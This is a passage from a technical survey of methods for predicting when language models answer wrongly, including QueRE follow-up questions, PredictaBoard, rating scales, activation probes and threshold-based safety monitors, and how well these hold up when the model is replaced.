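| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | 0.538 | 0.638 | 0.617 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented claims) | 0.614 | 0.673 | 0.653 |
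| DHate (hate speech) | 0.455 | 0.707 | 0.748 |

QueRE scores 0.12 higher on average than the answer probabilities and 0.02 higher than the five most probable tokens. For GPT-3.5, its average lead over the five tokens is below 0.01, and the five tokens do better on three of the five datasets. A single query therefore gives most of the benefit of the 50 follow-up questions for these two models.

The answer probabilities do so badly partly because the predictor is linear, and a linear rule cannot turn them into a confidence. On a yes-or-no question, "yes" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 both mean a confidence of 0.99, but a linear score puts them at opposite ends of its range.

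Another experiment supports this explanation. When Sam and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network, the AUROC achieved with what appear to be the same answer probabilities rose from 0.686 to 0.836 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on BoolQ. QueRE's AUROC rose only from 0.840 to 0.869, so its lead shrank from 0.15 to 0.03. The published baselines do not include a simple threshold on the probability of the chosen answer, which would have been the fairest test.

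On SQuAD, a set of open questions whose answers are passages from a given text, QueRE predicted the errors of the three Llama models with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96. For GPT-4o-mini it reached only 0.71, slightly below the 0.72 achieved by checking whether ten sampled answers agreed.

The follow-up questions can run in parallel, and fewer than 50 give most of the benefit. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama on SQuAD, five to ten questions took 0.17 seconds per example and gave an AUROC of about 0.90. The full set took 0.89 seconds and reached 0.95. If an interface returns no probabilities, the user can estimate each "yes" probability by sampling. In a test with GPT-3.5, sampling lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02, but it multiplies the number of replies the user pays for.

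### Predicting success from past results

A monitor can also ignore the model's probabilities and learn from the model's past results on other questions. It then needs only the new question, so it can reject the question before the user pays for an answer.

Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) built *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for predictors of language models' errors. They collected the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 multiple-choice questions. They turned each question into a list of numbers in four ways. For each model, they trained three kinds of classifier on each version to predict whether the model would answer correctly, which gave 492 pairs of model and predictor.

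Most of the predictors were close to chance, and the best had an error AUROC of about 0.7. The benchmark also measures coverage, the largest share of answers that can be accepted while reaching a given accuracy. The best pairs did well at 80% accuracy, but this isn't hard when the strongest model is right about 75% of the time without any rejection. At 90%, coverage fell drastically, and above 95% it was close to zero. Coverage was lower still when the predictors, which were trained on MMLU-Pro, were tested on a different benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

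A predictor might do better if it knew what makes a question hard. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each question on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, scientific knowledge and how unusual the question is. A rating of 0 means the question makes no demand on that scale, and the top rating covers levels 5 and above. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess, since guessing is easier when there are few options. A second language model rates the questions. *Scales++* (2025), which reuses most of the scales, uses GPT-4o for this.

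The ratings help a user see why a model will probably fail, for example when a question demands level 4 logical reasoning and the model can only handle level 2. To make the actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest on the 19 numbers for each of 15 language models. They used 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and compared the forest with two predictors that took the question's text as input. The table shows the average AUROC over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

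| Test questions | 19 ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings do no better than a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters, but the forest trains in four seconds, while the language model takes 300 hours on one graphics processor. The ratings help more on unfamiliar material, where both text-based predictors lose far more accuracy. The commentary *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* describes the gain over the fine-tuned model as marginal in AUROC and more noticeable in calibration. On new tasks, the forest's expected calibration error was 0.022, compared with 0.075 for the fine-tuned model.

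The AUROC of 0.84 and the weak results in PredictaBoard come from different kinds of test. Zhou and colleagues mixed questions from 20 benchmarks, some much harder than others, so a predictor can score well by distinguishing hard benchmarks from easy ones. PredictaBoard's main test stays within a single benchmark. A company that uses a language model for one job is probably closer to PredictaBoard's setup, so it should expect an AUROC below 0.84.

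For familiar tasks, an obvious baseline would be the model's past accuracy on each task. Zhou and colleagues mention only the overall average accuracy as a natural baseline, which cannot rank questions because it is the same for every question. Neither their main comparisons nor PredictaBoard's include the language models' own confidence. However, Pacchiardi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a trained predictor outperformed the models' own confidence on more than 100 tasks.

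### A fixed probe under new conditions

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tests whether an error detector keeps working without retraining when the inputs change. The detector is a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a language model's hidden activations, so it needs more than black-box access.

The task is deliberately artificial. Each prompt contains eight noun-action pairs, such as "gardener: sweep", followed by 64 random tokens as a distraction and then a question about which action belongs to one of the nouns. The language model has to choose from a pool of 25 actions. The pairings are new in every prompt, so the model cannot rely on facts it learned in training.

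The probe learns to predict the right action from the model's hidden activations. It often succeeds even when the model gives a wrong answer, which means that the model computed the information but did not use it. The probe's confidence alone is therefore a poor error detector, because it may be high when the model is wrong. Ravulapalli and colleagues instead score the agreement between the probe and the model. If the probe picks an action with confidence 0.9, the score is 0.9 when the model gives the same answer and −0.9 when it gives a different one.

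Across 16 open-weight models, this score's average AUROC for predicting errors was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence, measured as the gap between its two largest logits. Its lead over the entropy of the model's output was only 0.025, with a confidence interval from −0.025 to 0.078, so on familiar prompts the outputs alone may be about as informative as the probe.

To test transfer, the researchers trained the probe once for each of six models, then changed the prompts' nouns and actions, distracting text or amount of distraction, one at a time. The probe beat the model's confidence for all six models under each change, by 0.100 on average (95% confidence interval 0.065 to 0.136). With two changes at once, it did so for five of the six.

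This is encouraging, because many of the monitors in earlier sections lost much of their advantage on new data. But the task itself stays the same throughout, since the probe always has to find one action in a list that the prompt provides, and changes in real deployments are rarely so limited. The lead of 0.100 is also measured against confidence, although entropy was the stronger baseline on familiar prompts. Since the test covered only six models, the rise from 0.079 to 0.100 does not show that the probe's advantage grows when conditions change.

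### An outside verifier with a simple threshold

A second model can also judge a language model's output. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, ICML 2026) studies a monitor that does this while the language model is still writing. An outside verifier scores the text, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The researchers set the threshold by *risk control*, which keeps a chosen error rate below a target, much like ShiftGuard's certified thresholds.

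They compared this design with more complex monitors that use sequential hypothesis testing, which accumulates evidence as the text grows and stops once it has enough. The simple threshold was competitive on mathematical reasoning and on *red teaming* data, where people or programs try to provoke unsafe outputs. A team that already has a good verifier may therefore gain little from a more complex alarm rule.

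The result is about the alarm rule, so it does not show that a verifier beats the language model's own confidence. The verifier may also share the weaknesses of the model it checks.

### When the provider replaces the model

Providers often replace their models, and a monitor trained on the old model's errors may not work well on the new one. Probes are the most affected because a probe reads a fixed number of hidden activations and can't run on a model with a different number. Sam and colleagues left probes out of their transfer test for this reason.

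QueRE takes as input a model's answers to a fixed list of questions, so the input has the same length for every model. Sam and colleagues trained it on one size of Llama 3 and applied it to the next size up, using questions from SQuAD. The table compares this transferred predictor with one trained on the larger model's own errors. It also includes a baseline that needs no training on errors, the probability that the model answers "yes" to a single question about its confidence in its answer.

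| Change of model | Old predictor | Predictor trained on the new model | Single confidence question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion to 8 billion parameters | 0.841 | 0.949 | 0.793 |
| 8 billion to 70 billion parameters | 0.830 | 0.894 | 0.782 |

The old predictor still works on the new model, but it loses more than half of its lead over the single question, which falls from 0.156 to 0.048 in the first case and from 0.113 to 0.048 in the second. These models belong to one company's model family and differ mainly in size. A new generation with different training data could easily change more, and results on open-ended questions may not apply to classification.

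Other results from the same paper suggest that the follow-up answers depend heavily on the exact model. A linear classifier given only these answers could almost always tell which size of Llama had produced them. It could even distinguish the same model running at 16-bit and 32-bit precision, with an AUROC of at least 0.97. An old predictor may therefore be unreliable after the model changes, but a user could also detect an unannounced change by asking the same follow-up questions regularly. A harmless change to the system prompt, which told GPT-4o-mini to be helpful and cautious, was hardly detectable, so this check would not catch every small change.

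Some of the work of building an error predictor can be reused when the language model is replaced. In the method of Zhou and colleagues, the ratings describe the questions and do not depend on the model being tested. For a new model, the user runs it on the same questions, records which answers are right and trains a new random forest in seconds. Most of the work is in running the new model and grading its answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues also point to predictors that share information across many language models, which reduces the number of questions each new model has to answer.

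A stronger model's errors are harder to predict because there are fewer of them to learn from. Zhou and colleagues found too few very difficult questions to challenge the best models in their study, such as OpenAI's o1, and newer models have since surpassed those.

A user who keeps an old predictor also has to check its threshold, which the AUROCs in the transfer test do not evaluate. Suppose the old model was wrong on 10% of inputs and the new one is wrong on 4%. A predictor that still estimates the old error rates will reject too many correct answers, and it may miss kinds of errors that the old model never made. A labeled random sample of the new model's answers would reveal both problems. It would also show whether the old predictor still works better than a threshold on the new model's confidence.
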